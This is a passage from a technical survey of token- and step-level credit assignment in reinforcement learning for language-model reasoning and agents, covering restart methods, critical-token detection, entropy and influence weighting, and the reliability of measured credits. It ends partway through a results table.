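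On the olympiad set, which has the kind of problem the models trained on, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 25.0% with GRPO, 25.7% with RRPO and 25.5% with SRPO, against 26.0% before training. SRPO's largest leads came in other subjects, and some varied widely over the three random seeds. In physics, SRPO averaged 45.5% with a standard deviation of 11.8 points, while GRPO averaged 26.9% with a standard deviation of 6.8. In materials science, SRPO averaged 39.3% and GRPO 29.4%, with smaller spreads.

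The same experiments included the tree form of SPO, which did no better than GRPO on many of the datasets. With the larger model, SPO scored 66.7% to GRPO's 66.1% on commonsense questions, 29.0% to 29.4% in materials science, and 24.5% to 26.9% in physics. SPO led in the tests by Guo and colleagues, but those used 216 answers per question, so its gains may depend on a bigger tree than eight rollouts allow.

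For programming, Samanta and colleagues trained OLMo on 383 problems from LiveCodeBench and tested it on the same problems with different unit tests. SRPO achieved a higher pass rate than GRPO and reached the same pass rates two to three times as fast, while RRPO performed much like GRPO. They then had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, judge the step where each answer first went wrong. About half of SRPO's restarts came at or before that step, so the prefix was free of errors, and the other half came after it and kept the mistake. At least one of the four new endings succeeded in 28.7% of the groups with a clean prefix and in 16.3% of those with a faulty one.

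This is good evidence that placement matters, though clean prefixes may also be more common on easier problems. 98% of OLMo's replies gave only the number of the faulty step, with no reasoning. A model that reasons before it answers might do better, as such a critic did in tests by Shan and colleagues.

Even well-placed restarts often provide no training signal. In the programming run, all four endings had the same result in 65–88% of restart groups, so every weight in those groups was zero. Results were identical in 31–66% of ordinary groups. Only 3.9% of the new endings passed at the start of training, and 12.5% passed at the end. This may be why mixing four ordinary rollouts with four restarted ones did better on most test sets than using all eight for restarts.

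### What happens to incidental tokens

SRPO masks the shared prefix so that it gets no gradient from the restarted rollouts, but the mask has only a small effect. The four weights in a group sum to zero and the prefix is the same in all four rollouts, so even without the mask its gradients would cancel if the rollouts were equally long. In practice their lengths differ, and the loss divides each weight by the rollout's length, so a small remainder would be left without the mask.

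Masking also gives each remaining token more weight, because the loss is divided by a shorter length. In groups with mixed results, Samanta and colleagues found that the update per token was typically about 1.2 times as large for restarted rollouts as for ordinary ones. Credit within the new ending is uniform, so filler gets the same extra weight as a decisive correction.

| Method | Tokens that the reward does not push | Incidental tokens that it still pushes |
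|---|---|---|
| SPO with the mask | Tokens with a probability of 0.9 or more, and segments with zero credit | Free choices of wording inside credited segments |
| TEMPO | None, if the group's results are mixed | All of them, with extra credit or blame at forks |
| SSVPO | Steps with zero credit | Wording inside credited steps |
| RRPO and SRPO | The prefix before the restart | All wording in the new endings and in the ordinary rollouts |

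As with uniform credit, the average push on an incidental token is zero when its credit depends only on rewards it cannot influence. The methods therefore differ mainly in how much random movement they leave. Restarts may even add some, since half of SRPO's rollouts are ordinary ones with uniform credit throughout.

### How small should the unit of credit be?

Samanta and colleagues argue that single tokens are too fine a unit when the only reward comes at the end, and that fixed blocks of tokens or cuts at uncertain tokens can split a thought. Their models write one step at a time and mark where each step ends, with at most 20 steps of up to 256 tokens. A program can then restart between steps without putting the model in an unusual position, and the model can identify a wrong step much more easily than it could identify a wrong token.

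They did not test this argument against smaller units, but Guo and colleagues' experiments offer it some support. Segments of two cutpoints did only slightly better than segments of five, and segments of 100 did much worse. The answers were short, so using 100 cutpoints per segment amounts to giving the whole answer uniform credit. It is less clear whether the boundaries must also make sense to a reader, since SPO places its cuts without regard to meaning and still does better than cutting at line breaks.

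A rough calculation suggests why finer segments soon stop helping. If v is the chance of solving the problem, the squared true credits add up to v(1 − v) on average, however many segments there are. With n segments, a filler token therefore shares a true credit whose average square is v(1 − v)/n. Estimating that credit from K continuations per cut adds noise that does not shrink as n grows. Its variance is about 2v(1 − v)/K if the outcome stays open until the end, and about half that if the outcome settles at an even pace. With nine continuations per cut, this variance exceeds the average squared credit beyond about five segments in the first case and nine in the second. Cutting more finely than that requires more continuations and barely reduces the random push on filler, unless each estimate also gets more samples.

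## Can critical tokens be picked out, and does training on them alone work?

Estimating the value at every token would identify the critical ones, but it requires sampling too many continuations to be practical during training. Some researchers instead replace a token, let the model finish the answer and check whether the result changes. Others use measures that don't require generating new text, such as the model's uncertainty about the next token at each position.

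### Where a wrong answer becomes hopeless

Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Tokens Matter*, collected 100 wrong answers to MATH problems and 100 to GSM8K problems, and sampled 64 continuations after every token. They define the critical token as the first one where none of the 64 continuations is correct and fewer than 5% are correct after any later token. All 100 MATH answers and 99 of the GSM8K answers had one. In their example, the critical token is "owed", and replacing it with "paid" makes a correct answer much more likely.

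Human annotators had marked the error in each answer. The critical token differed from the marked error in 65% of the GSM8K answers and 87% of the MATH answers. For MATH, it came before the marked error 56 times and after it 31 times. It can come earlier because a poor choice of method can doom an answer before the model writes anything false, and later because the model sometimes recovers from a mistake.

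Lin and colleagues then banned the critical token and made the model choose another at the same position. About 30% of single attempts succeeded, and over 90% of the problems had at least one success in 64 attempts. This doesn't show that the token was special, since a wrong answer resumed from an early enough point always has some chance of success. *Finding the Cracks* (2026) used a different method to identify candidate tokens in the early steps of 100 wrong answers. Replacing these raised accuracy considerably more than replacing random tokens. If the random tokens came from all parts of the answer, some of that difference reflects position, because replacing a token late in a wrong answer leaves less chance to correct it.

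Sampling 64 continuations per token means 12,800 for an answer of 200 tokens. To avoid this, Lin and colleagues trained one copy of the model on correct answers and another on wrong ones. With P⁺ and P⁻ for the probabilities that the two copies give a token, its score s is

log s = (1 + β) log P⁺ − β log P⁻ − log Z

where β is a setting and Z makes the scores at each position sum to 1. A low score marks a token that is typical of wrong answers. They used the scores in a version of DPO that penalizes mainly these tokens, and it beat other DPO variants on both datasets.

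### Searching for jumps in the chance of success

The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a Microsoft language model, describes a faster search for what it calls pivotal tokens. The search estimates the chance of success at both ends of a stretch of text. If the two estimates are close, it drops the stretch. Otherwise it splits the stretch in two and repeats the test on each part. If the chance of success jumps only once in a 1,000-token answer, this takes about a dozen estimates instead of a thousand. The search can miss a rise and a fall that cancel within one stretch, so it finds every pivotal token only if the chance of success moves mostly in one direction.

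Each pivotal token becomes a DPO example whose two answers are single tokens. The question is the prompt plus the text before the jump, the preferred answer is a token that raises the chance of success, and the rejected answer is a token that lowers it. No other token in the solution gets an update. According to the report, ordinary DPO would be noisy because improbable words have large gradients. In its example, the pivotal word had a probability of 0.31, and many harmless words in the same solution had much lower probabilities, so their gradients would outweigh the pivotal word's.

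### Supervised training on indispensable tokens

Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, tested correct answers with a substitution method that takes less compute. They took GSM8K problems that a model solves with greedy decoding, which means always writing the most probable token. For each token in the solution, they substituted the model's second choice and let the model finish greedily, then did the same with its third choice. They called a token critical if both substitutions led to a wrong answer. Between 6.7% and 11.6% of tokens were critical, depending on the model.

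They then trained each model on its own correct solutions, with a loss that covers only the critical tokens. This is supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, because it uses no rewards and only trains the model to make the chosen tokens more probable. The table gives average accuracy on 11 mathematics benchmarks, in percent. The high-entropy column shows the results of training on the same share of tokens, but using those where the model was least certain.

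| Model | Share of tokens critical | All tokens | High-entropy tokens | Critical tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5% | 49.3 | 50.1 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7% | 52.8 | 55.4 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 61.1 | 60.7 | 63.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 9.8% | 38.7 | 37.8 | 39.2 |
| OLMo2-7B | 11.6% | 39.7 | 39.3 | 42.3 |

The strict test, which counts a token as critical only when both substitutions fail, also worked better than a loose one that requires only one failure. With Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were 59.2 and 57.2, respectively.

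These gains may not carry over to reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own greedy answers pushes every token towards a probability of 1, which gradually removes alternatives at filler positions unless filler is left out of the loss. In reinforcement learning, uniform credit pushes the probabilities of filler tokens both up and down, and the pushes average out. Ruan and colleagues then ran GRPO on the fine-tuned models. The models fine-tuned on critical tokens kept higher entropy and reached higher accuracy on GSM8K and MATH, but GRPO itself still used uniform credit.

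### Necessary tokens and decisive tokens

Numbers made up over 80% of the critical tokens in Qwen2.5-7B's answers and over half in Llama3.1-8B's. A wrong digit usually makes the result wrong, so the substitution test flags digits even where the model would almost never write a wrong one. The test treats a second choice with a probability of 0.4 the same as one with a probability of 0.001.

A token of probability π has an advantage of at most 1 − π. Critical tokens in Qwen2.5-7B's answers had an average probability of 0.905, so their average advantage was at most about 0.1. Other tokens had nearly the same average probability, 0.904. So most of the tokens this test finds are necessary for the answer, but the model was already likely to get them right. Lin and colleagues' test comes closer to finding decisive tokens, because it samples continuations and the 30% success rate after replacement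 shows that the model often had a good alternative.

### Training where the model was undecided

The most influential of the cheap signals is entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. With p₁, p₂ and so on for the probabilities of all the tokens in the vocabulary, the entropy at position t is

Hₜ = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote on AIME problems. About half the positions had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth had an entropy above 0.672. The words with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose". These words, which the paper calls forks, often open a new line of reasoning.

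They then trained three Qwen3 base models with DAPO, setting the loss to zero for all but the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. The table compares the results with those of DAPO on all tokens, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Average accuracy, all tokens | Average accuracy, top 20% | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top 20% | Average answer length, all tokens → top 20% |
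|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 54.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 | 4,022 → 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 64.4 | 38.1 | 42.9 | 4,752 → 7,628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6 | 70.7 | 45.6 | 56.7 | 5,849 → 7,227 |

Training only on the other 80% of tokens did much worse than training on all of them. Wang and colleagues suggest the mask helps by preserving exploration, since overall entropy stayed higher with the top 20% than with the top 10%, the top 50% or all tokens. The answers also became 24% to 61% longer, so some of the gain may come from longer reasoning. Both explanations could hold even if the mask did not select the tokens responsible for the reward.

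Entropy measures how uncertain the model was about a token, not how much the token mattered. If a model opens half its answers with "First" and half with "To start", the entropy is log 2, or about 0.693. This is just above 0.672, so a mask with that threshold keeps the opening token for training. If a model makes a fatal sign error one time in ten, the wrong sign has an advantage of −0.9, but the entropy at that position is only 0.33, so the mask discards it.

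The mask stops random drift at positions where the model strongly prefers one token, but it keeps the positions where several tokens are about equally likely, and drift is fastest there. Ruan and colleagues found almost no difference in entropy between critical and other tokens (0.196 against 0.211 in Qwen2.5-7B, and 1.705 against 1.671 in Llama3.1-8B).

### Weighting tokens by their influence on the answer

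*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, or OAR, argues for the same reason that credit should depend on the outcome and not on uncertainty. OAR works as follows:

1. The program replaces one token of a finished answer with a padding token, a placeholder with no content.
2. It runs the model over the altered text and reads off P₍ₜ₎, the new probabilities for the final answer. P is the original set.
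3. The token's influence is the KL divergence between them, Iₜ = KL(P ‖ P₍ₜ₎).
4. After taking logarithms, the program rescales the influences within each answer to run from 0 to 1. Call the result uₜ.
5. It turns uₜ into a weight, using a threshold τ of 0.4 and a boost β of 2:

ωₜ = uₜ/τ if uₜ < τ

ωₜ = 1 + β(uₜ − τ)/(1 − τ) if uₜ ≥ τ

6. It scales the weights so that they average 1 over the answer, and multiplies them by the rollout's GRPO weight.

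The last step keeps the total credit of each answer the same as in GRPO, so OAR only moves credit from less influential tokens to more influential ones. A faster version, OAR-G, replaces the first three steps. It adds a little random noise to the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model, measures how much the answer probabilities shift, and uses the gradient of that shift to estimate every token's influence at once. The table gives the average scores.

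| Model | GRPO | Random weights | Entropy bonus | OAR-G | OAR with replaced tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 47.8 | 47.8 | 48.9 | 49.2 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.3 | 51.1 | 52.5 | 53.2 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.3 | 56.8 | 57.9 | 59.2 | 59.5 |

For the 7-billion-parameter models, these averages mix accuracy on a single attempt with the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts. The gain over GRPO is about two points, and an entropy bonus achieves between a quarter and three fifths of that. The gain also depends on the threshold. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH problems, OAR-G scored 78.1 at a threshold of 0.3 and 74.2 at 0.7, compared with 75.8 for GRPO. At a threshold of 0, which only boosts tokens, training became unstable and the score fell to 61.3.

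As a check, the OAR experiments ranked the tokens of 500 answers by influence and compared the ranking with a greedy substitution test like Ruan and colleagues'. Tokens whose replacement made a correct answer wrong ranked higher by influence than by entropy. But both methods measure the effect of a forced change, however unlikely the model was to make it. For example, a digit copied into the final answer has a large influence even if the model was certain to write it.

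### Weights without a sign

OAR's weights are never negative, so only the reward determines whether a token becomes more or less probable. If a rollout contains a correct and influential step but fails because of a later mistake, OAR penalizes the correct step more than GRPO would. Credit based on the change in value from before the step to after it would be positive.

Unlike uniform credit, influence weights can also steadily push the model toward particular incidental tokens. Entropy depends only on the prefix, so an entropy mask treats "So" and "Hence" alike and the average update remains zero. Influence depends on which word the model wrote. In the three-step example, if the weighting multiplies the credit of "So" by 1.5 and that of "Hence" by 0.5 after the right method, a rollout with "So" raises the log-odds of "So" by 0.375, and one with "Hence" lowers them by 0.125. On average they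 rise by 0.125 per rollout, half as fast as the model learns the right method, although the choice of word doesn't affect the reward.

After the wrong method, the push goes in the opposite direction. The two pushes cancel only if the model treats both situations alike and reaches them equally often, which becomes less true as the model improves. No published experiment seems to have measured the size of this effect in real training.

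### Masking whole calculations

Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, mask spans of text instead of single tokens. Pattern matching finds up to ten spans per answer, such as equations and sentences, and the program replaces each span in turn with padding. A span's importance is the drop in the log-probability of the answer a:

I(span) = log P(a | full reasoning) − log P(a | reasoning without the span)

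The program rescales these scores within each answer and maps them to weights from 0.5 to 4. Tokens outside the spans get a weight of 1 and tokens in the final answer get 1.5. The weights multiply the DAPO loss. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K after 500 steps, averaged over three random seeds.

| Model | Uniform | Masking | Random weights | Inverted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 83.4 | 84.3 | 82.5 | 81.9 |
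| Qwen2.5-3B | 85.6 | 86.7 | 85.8 | 85.3 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 78.2 | 78.9 | 78.1 | 76.4 |

The gains are about one point, and only Qwen2.5-3B's was statistically significant. The inverted weights, which favor unimportant spans, did worst with every model. This is better evidence than the gains that the scores contain real information. Masking did not help on programming problems, where the best result was 53.7% with masking and 54.2% without. Khandoga and colleagues point out that a program has no single line that everything depends on, and that their patterns search for arithmetic, not loops or conditions.

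The scores are less convincing. They run into the hundreds, which seems too large for a change in the log-probability of a short number, so the scored text may have been much longer than the answer. In the published example, a problem about dishes that contain mango, the calculation 1/6 × 36 = 6 gets the highest score, 806. But the phrase "Break down the problem step by step" scores 387, more than any line that restates the given numbers, while the final subtraction scores only 102. The paper's formula gives the phrase a weight of 1.9 and the subtraction a weight of 0.5.

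Khandoga and colleagues also found that 3.5% of spans were distractors, which made the model's answer more probable when masked. Distractors were slightly more common in correct answers (4.9% of spans) than in wrong ones (3.2%). The paper notes that 76% of distractors were in wrong answers and suggests that padding is associated with failure, but wrong answers supplied 83% of all spans. In a wrong answer, the score also measures support for the wrong result, so a distractor there may be a sound step towards the right one.

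### Action tokens in agents

Unlike a mathematics answer, an agent's output divides visibly into reasoning followed by a short command that acts on its environment. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Action Bottleneck*, counted the tokens that small Qwen2.5 models wrote in three puzzle games and a simulated web shop. Before training, commands made up 2.6% to 15.3% of the tokens.

Their method, ActFocus, gives each reasoning token a weight of α = 0.1. A token in a command gets

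wₜ = 1 + β · sigmoid((Eₜ − μ)/σ)

with β = 0.5. The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of E over the command tokens in the batch. Eₜ is the token's energy. It comes from the scores f that a frozen copy of the starting model gives to every token v in the vocabulary, before turning them into probabilities:

Eₜ = −log Σᵥ exp(fᵥ)

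The loss is divided by the sum of the weights. In a run where commands make up 3.9% of the tokens, ActFocus raises their share of the total weight to about a third. The table shows success rates (%) with GRPO at the best point in training and at the end.

| Task and model size | GRPO, best | GRPO, end | ActFocus, best | ActFocus, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 3B | 17.8 | 0.0 | 23.2 | 23.2 |
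| FrozenLake, 3B | 26.2 | 12.5 | 19.1 | 6.8 |
| Sudoku, 1.5B | 70.9 | 15.8 | 80.9 | 79.5 |
| Web shop, right product bought, 3B | 44.9 | 14.1 | 51.6 | 51.6 |

GRPO collapsed late in training on most tasks, so ActFocus's largest gains, up to 64 points, come from preventing that collapse. The two methods' peak scores are 5 to 10 points apart, and ActFocus does worse on FrozenLake, where the agent can slip onto the wrong square. With PPO, ActFocus had the higher final score in every setting.

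About half of the gain in the web shop doesn't depend on energy. With PPO, uniform weights reached 22.7%, just lowering the weights for reasoning reached 29.7%, and the full method reached 36.7%. Setting β to 2 lowered the result to 25.4%, and replacing energy with entropy gave 30.9%. Energy is an odd measure of uncertainty, because adding 5 to every score lowers the energy by 5 but leaves the probabilities unchanged.

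The paper's main evidence that commands hold the training signal is a correlation of 0.54 in Sokoban between the average energy of command tokens and the variance of the rewards for the same prompt. The correlation for reasoning tokens was about zero. Because this compares prompts with each other, it shows that energy helps predict which puzzles the model solves only some of the time, but not which tokens within a run made the difference. If the model has already decided in its reasoning to push the box up, the command "Up" is nearly certain and has almost no advantage, and the decisive choice was somewhere in the reasoning. ActFocus may work partly because it removes most of the noise from long reasoning text. Removing the reasoning from the update entirely (α = 0) eventually made web shop training collapse.

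### When the signals lose their meaning

Many small training runs use LoRA, a method that freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. In *ARCA*, Lafuente-Mercado (2026) argues that several token signals become uninformative in this setting. One is the difference between the log-probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give a token. An adapter can change the model only a little, so these differences are tiny for every token.

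Tiny scores cause trouble when a program turns them into weights that sum to 1. The program usually adds a small constant to each score to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose the scores lie between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶. If the constant is 10⁻⁴, all the weights are within 1% of each other and credit is almost uniform again. If the constant is 10⁻¹², some tokens get 100 times the weight of others because of differences that may be meaningless. Lafuente-Mercado proposes checking for both failures with the effective-token ratio, 1/(T Σ wₜ²) for an answer of T tokens. The ratio is 1 for uniform weights and 0.01 if ten tokens in a thousand share all the credit equally.

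Entropy and surprisal (the negative log-probability of the chosen token) do vary from token to token, but under LoRA the variation comes mostly from the frozen model, so it is a poor indicator of what training has changed. This may not be specific to LoRA. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on all tokens with DAPO, 87% of the positions in the top fifth by entropy were the same at the end of training as at the start.

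Lafuente-Mercado's alternative runs the model with and without the adapter and weights each token by the distance between the two final hidden states, the vectors from which the model computes its next-token probabilities:

wₜ ∝ ‖hₜ(with adapter) − hₜ(without adapter)‖

In seven GRPO runs with Qwen3-1.7B on MATH, all with one random seed, these weights avoided both extremes and reached accuracy competitive with the other weightings. But the distance shows where training has already changed the model, not where a change would earn more reward. If earlier updates happened to change the probability of an unimportant token, that token gets more weight, and later random changes to it become larger.

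## How reliable is a measured token credit?

Luck alone can make a token's measured credit large, because the credit is usually the difference between two averages, each over a few yes-or-no rewards. Methods that pick out critical tokens nevertheless treat a large credit as evidence that the token mattered.

### How often filler looks critical

Suppose a filler token follows a prefix of value 0.5 and leaves the value unchanged. A program samples K continuations before the token and K after it, and flags the token as critical if the two success rates differ by at least 0.5. Each continuation is then like a fair coin toss. The successes on one side plus the failures on the other make up the number of heads in 2K tosses, which equals K when the two sides have the same number of successes. With K = 4, the two sides must differ by at least 2 successes, so eight tosses must give at most 2 heads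 or at least 6. The chance of that is

2 × (1 + 8 + 28) / 2⁸ ≈ 0.29

With K = 9, the two sides must differ by at least 5 successes, and the chance is

2 × (1 + 18 + 153 + 816 + 3,060) / 2¹⁸ ≈ 0.031

A program that searches for critical tokens repeats this test at every position. Suppose the value of an answer stays at 0.5 for 200 filler tokens, and then one decisive token raises it to 1.

| Continuations per prefix | Chance of flagging a filler token | Filler tokens flagged, out of 200 | Chance of flagging the decisive token |
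|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 58 | 69% |
| 9 | 3.1% | 6 | 50% |
| 16 | 0.7% | 1.4 | 60% |

At K = 9, the program flags about twelve filler tokens for every decisive one it finds. It often misses the decisive token because that token's true credit is exactly 0.5, so a slightly lucky sample before the token pushes the measured credit below the threshold.

False alarms occur at tokens where the outcome of the answer is still undecided. At a value of 0.9, the chance of a false alarm falls to 7% with K = 4 and to 0.07% with K = 9, and at a value of 1 it is zero. Short answers whose outcome is settled early therefore produce few false alarms, while a long answer that stays undecided for thousands of tokens can produce hundreds.

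Measuring the flagged tokens again removes most of the false alarms, since a filler token has only a 3.1% chance of being flagged again at K = 9. The second measurement must use new continuations, because the tokens were flagged partly by chance in the first ones.

The harm from false alarms depends on how a method uses the credit. VinePPO uses it directly as a weight, so errors in both directions average out over many rollouts. A method that keeps only tokens above a threshold also keeps the filler tokens with the largest errors, and trains on them as if they had been decisive. These errors aren't tied to particular wording, so they waste training data and add random drift rather than a consistent bias.

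Lin and colleagues' stricter rule flags a token only if all 64 attempts fail, so it almost never flags one with a value of 0.5. But a prefix from which the model still succeeds 2% of the time produces 64 failures 27% of the time, so the rule can place the critical token too early.

### Replaying the same prefix

Resampling also assumes that feeding a prefix back to the model restores the state in which it wrote the next token. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured how far this is true. While a model writes, the program running it caches intermediate results for all earlier tokens. Re-feeding the text recomputes them with slightly different results, because computers round when they add, so a sum depends slightly on the order of its terms. That order depends on which other requests the program is processing at the same time, and on whether it processes the text in one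 block or token by token.

Matteson sampled eight answers to each of a set of GSM8K problems and picked tokens where the model's first choice was less than 2.7 times as probable as its second. The credit was the average reward of K continuations after the sampled token minus the average after the best alternative. Matteson then measured every credit three times, using the same random seeds each time:

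1. The first pass continued from the cached results of the original answer.
2. The second pass repeated the first, to show how much the measurement varies by itself.
3. The third pass cleared the cache and re-fed the text.

The models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO, and Phi-4-mini. The table shows how often a credit's sign (positive, zero or negative) differed from the first pass, among tokens with a nonzero credit in at least one pass. The last two columns compare the tokens that would count as critical in each pass, meaning those with an absolute credit of at least 0.5. Overlap is the number of tokens critical in both passes divided by the number critical in at least one.

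| Setting | Sign differs, repeat | Sign differs, re-fed text | Overlap, repeat | Overlap, re-fed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, K = 4 | 15.1% | 33.8% | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, K = 8 | 10.4% | 35.7% | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, K = 16 | 23.0% | 36.8% | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, greedy, K = 1 | 13.8% | 40.2% | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| GRPO-trained model, K = 4 | 9.1% | 35.4% | 0.88 | 0.66 |
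| Phi-4-mini, K = 4 | 20.8% | 48.6% | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, K = 4, batch-invariant | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Identical repeats disagreed on 9–23% of these credits, and re-feeding the text raised the disagreement by another 14–28 percentage points. The second figure is slightly inflated because the comparison includes tokens whose credit became nonzero only after re-feeding. Among tokens with a nonzero credit in the first pass, the increase is 7–21 points.

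Most changes were between zero and a small positive or negative credit. Re-feeding turned a positive credit negative, or the reverse, in only 0.5–6.2% of cases. In the main setting, the average credit moved by −0.011, which is within the range expected by chance. Re-feeding had a larger effect on which tokens were selected as critical, because a small change in credit can move a token across the threshold. At Phi-4-mini's overlap score of 0.34, two lists of 100 critical tokens would share only about half their entries.

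In the last row, the program used batch-invariant kernels, arithmetic routines that give the same result whatever else the program is processing. All three passes agreed on all 395 tokens. This is strong evidence that rounding caused the differences, although Matteson tested the fix in only one setting, on ten problems.

### What replay noise undermines

Replay noise probably matters less than sampling error for methods that draw random continuations. Even with no replay noise, two independent measurements of a filler token at a value of 0.5 would differ in sign 66% of the time at K = 4. Matteson's rates are lower because all three passes used the same seeds. Re-feeding changes the model's probabilities only slightly, so presumably its main effect is to make the same seed produce a different continuation. VinePPO draws new continuations anyway, and averages them over many steps and rollouts.

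The greedy row is more troubling because re-feeding changed 40% of the signs in Matteson's greedy setting and left an overlap of only 0.59, even though greedy decoding involves no random draws. Ruan and colleagues' substitution test may therefore give different results when repeated, and a published list of critical tokens may not be reproducible token by token. Broader findings, such as the large share of numbers among the critical tokens in some models, are safer because they average over many tokens.

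Batch-invariant kernels make a measurement repeatable without making it more accurate. With K = 4 and fixed seeds, a filler token where the value is 0.5 still has a 29% chance of a false alarm, which would then recur in every repeat. The kernels also slow the model down somewhat.

Matteson's study covers one family of easy problems, one serving program and only tokens where the model was close to undecided. Matteson did not repeat the re-feeding pass, so the study does not show how much that pass varies between runs. Some training programs keep the cache between the original answer and its continuations, and may resume the exact state without their developers knowing. Matteson develops a tool for saving a model's exact state, but recommends first trying batch-invariant kernels, which others developed.

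### What a credit depends on

Even when a token's credit is measured perfectly, it depends on what the token is compared with. Suppose the model writes token A with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2, and then succeeds 60%, 90% and 0% of the time, respectively. The value of the prefix is 0.57, so the advantage of A is +0.03. Compared with B, the most probable alternative, as in Matteson's test, A's credit is −0.3. Compared with C, it is +0.6.

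A common choice is to compare a token with the model's other options only, leaving out the token itself. If π is the probability of the chosen token, the prefix's value is π times the token's own Q plus 1 − π times the average Q of the alternatives. It follows that

Q(s, a) − average Q of the alternatives = A(s, a) / (1 − π)

A substitution test compares a token's expected reward with the average for the alternatives, weighted by how likely the model is to write each one. This difference equals the token's advantage divided by the probability that the model writes a different token. Token A has an advantage of 0.03 and a probability of 50%, so the difference is 0.03 / 0.5 = +0.06. For a token the model writes 99% of the time, the difference is 100 times the advantage, so substitution tests can flag near-certain digits.

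A token's credit also depends on how the model continues the answer. A step that is decisive for a weak model has almost no credit once the model has learned to take it reliably. At temperature 0, a prefix has a value of either 0 or 1, so a token can have a credit of 1 at that setting and 0.1 at a higher temperature. A limit on answer length can give a long but sound approach negative credit. Zhang therefore asks researchers to report any credit together with the alternatives, the model and settings that finish the answer, the length limit and the scorer.

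### When a comparison identifies cause and effect

Zhang compares two branches that start from the same restored state, one taking the original step and the other taking a substitute drawn from the declared alternatives. Zhang proves that the average difference in reward between them is an unbiased estimate of the step's causal effect if the state includes everything that affects what happens next and both branches use the same model, settings and scorer afterwards. Using the same random numbers in both branches, as TRPO's vine version could, does not change what the comparison estimates.

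Without a restored state, a record of text, actions and rewards may not even reveal whether a step helped or hurt. Zhang's counterexample has a hidden coin, which lands on 1 or 0 with equal probability. The recorded text is always the same, the agent's action always matches the coin, and the reward is always 1. Two different worlds fit this record:

| Coin | Action taken | Recorded reward | Reward for the other action, first world | Reward for the other action, second world |
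|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first world, action 1 always succeeds and action 0 succeeds half the time, so the average effect of action 1 over action 0 is +1/2. In the second world, the effect is −1/2. No amount of recorded data can distinguish the two worlds, because the agent never takes action 1.

If the record contains everything the model saw, a hidden factor cannot explain its choice of token, because a language model draws each token from probabilities that depend only on its context. Agent records are often less complete. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *RTPO* that agents often work from a shortened or summarized history, while training recomputes the probabilities from the full one. Their method therefore saves the exact context of each turn. Even with a complete record, a long run rarely passes through the same prefix twice,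 so there is usually nothing to compare a step with. Measuring the step's effect then requires going back and trying a different one.

### Restoring an agent's environment

For an agent that uses tools, going back to an earlier point means restoring the environment as well as the text, because re-feeding the text does not undo the agent's edits. Part of the state never appears in the text. For example, the agent sees only the results of its database queries, and a website may keep session data on its server. Outside services can also change between two branches or fail in one of them.

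Copying only the files is often not enough to reproduce a task's state. *SWE-agent*-style systems run each task in a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. According to *TimeTravelContainer* (2026), the usual way to copy a container, saving it and starting it again, loses everything its programs held in memory. TimeTravelContainer instead copies running programs, memory, files and network state together. *DeltaBox* (2026) saves files and program memory as one consistent checkpoint while the agent waits for the model's next response. *BunshinRL* (2026), which is meant for web and desktop tasks, briefly freezes the whole workspace before copying it. None of these can rewind a service outside the sandbox.

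*Branching Policy Optimization* assumes that a restored sandbox behaves exactly like the original, and its proof that the credit is unbiased depends on this. For software repair, it saves snapshots through the container's file system, which would miss a server running in the background. That may do little harm when each command finishes before the next one starts. These snapshots take about 1.9 seconds each, compared with 182 seconds for an average run.

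A perfect snapshot also holds fixed facts that the agent did not know. If a bug is equally likely to be in either of two files and the agent happens to open the right one first, a comparison from the restored state gives that action positive credit. Like a lucky tool reply, this luck averages out over many tasks but not within a single run.

### Trying another action in the real repository

*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to individual steps when training software agents. The method selects up to four steps in a run, favouring those where the model was uncertain and those that change files. For each one, it restores the repository to its state before the step, samples a different action, and lets the model continue to the end. The original action's credit is the reward of the original run minus the reward of the new one. All other steps keep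 GRPO's uniform credit.

The method needs the environment to behave the same way on every run, so Li and colleagues ran the known correct fix for each task three times, with different random seeds and test orders. They dropped tasks whose test results varied, which removed 6.8% of the candidates from one collection and 9.4% from another. They also use a frozen copy of the software packages, so that every branch installs the same versions, and replay recorded responses to web requests. The filter on test results does not check whether the commands an agent runs along the way always return the same output.

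To test how much imperfect replay matters, Li and colleagues replaced the output of some replayed steps with output from another run. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified bugs fixed after training with a reduced budget and one random seed. GRPO fixed 33.4%.

| Replayed steps with altered output | One continuation per step | Two continuations per step |
|---|---|---|
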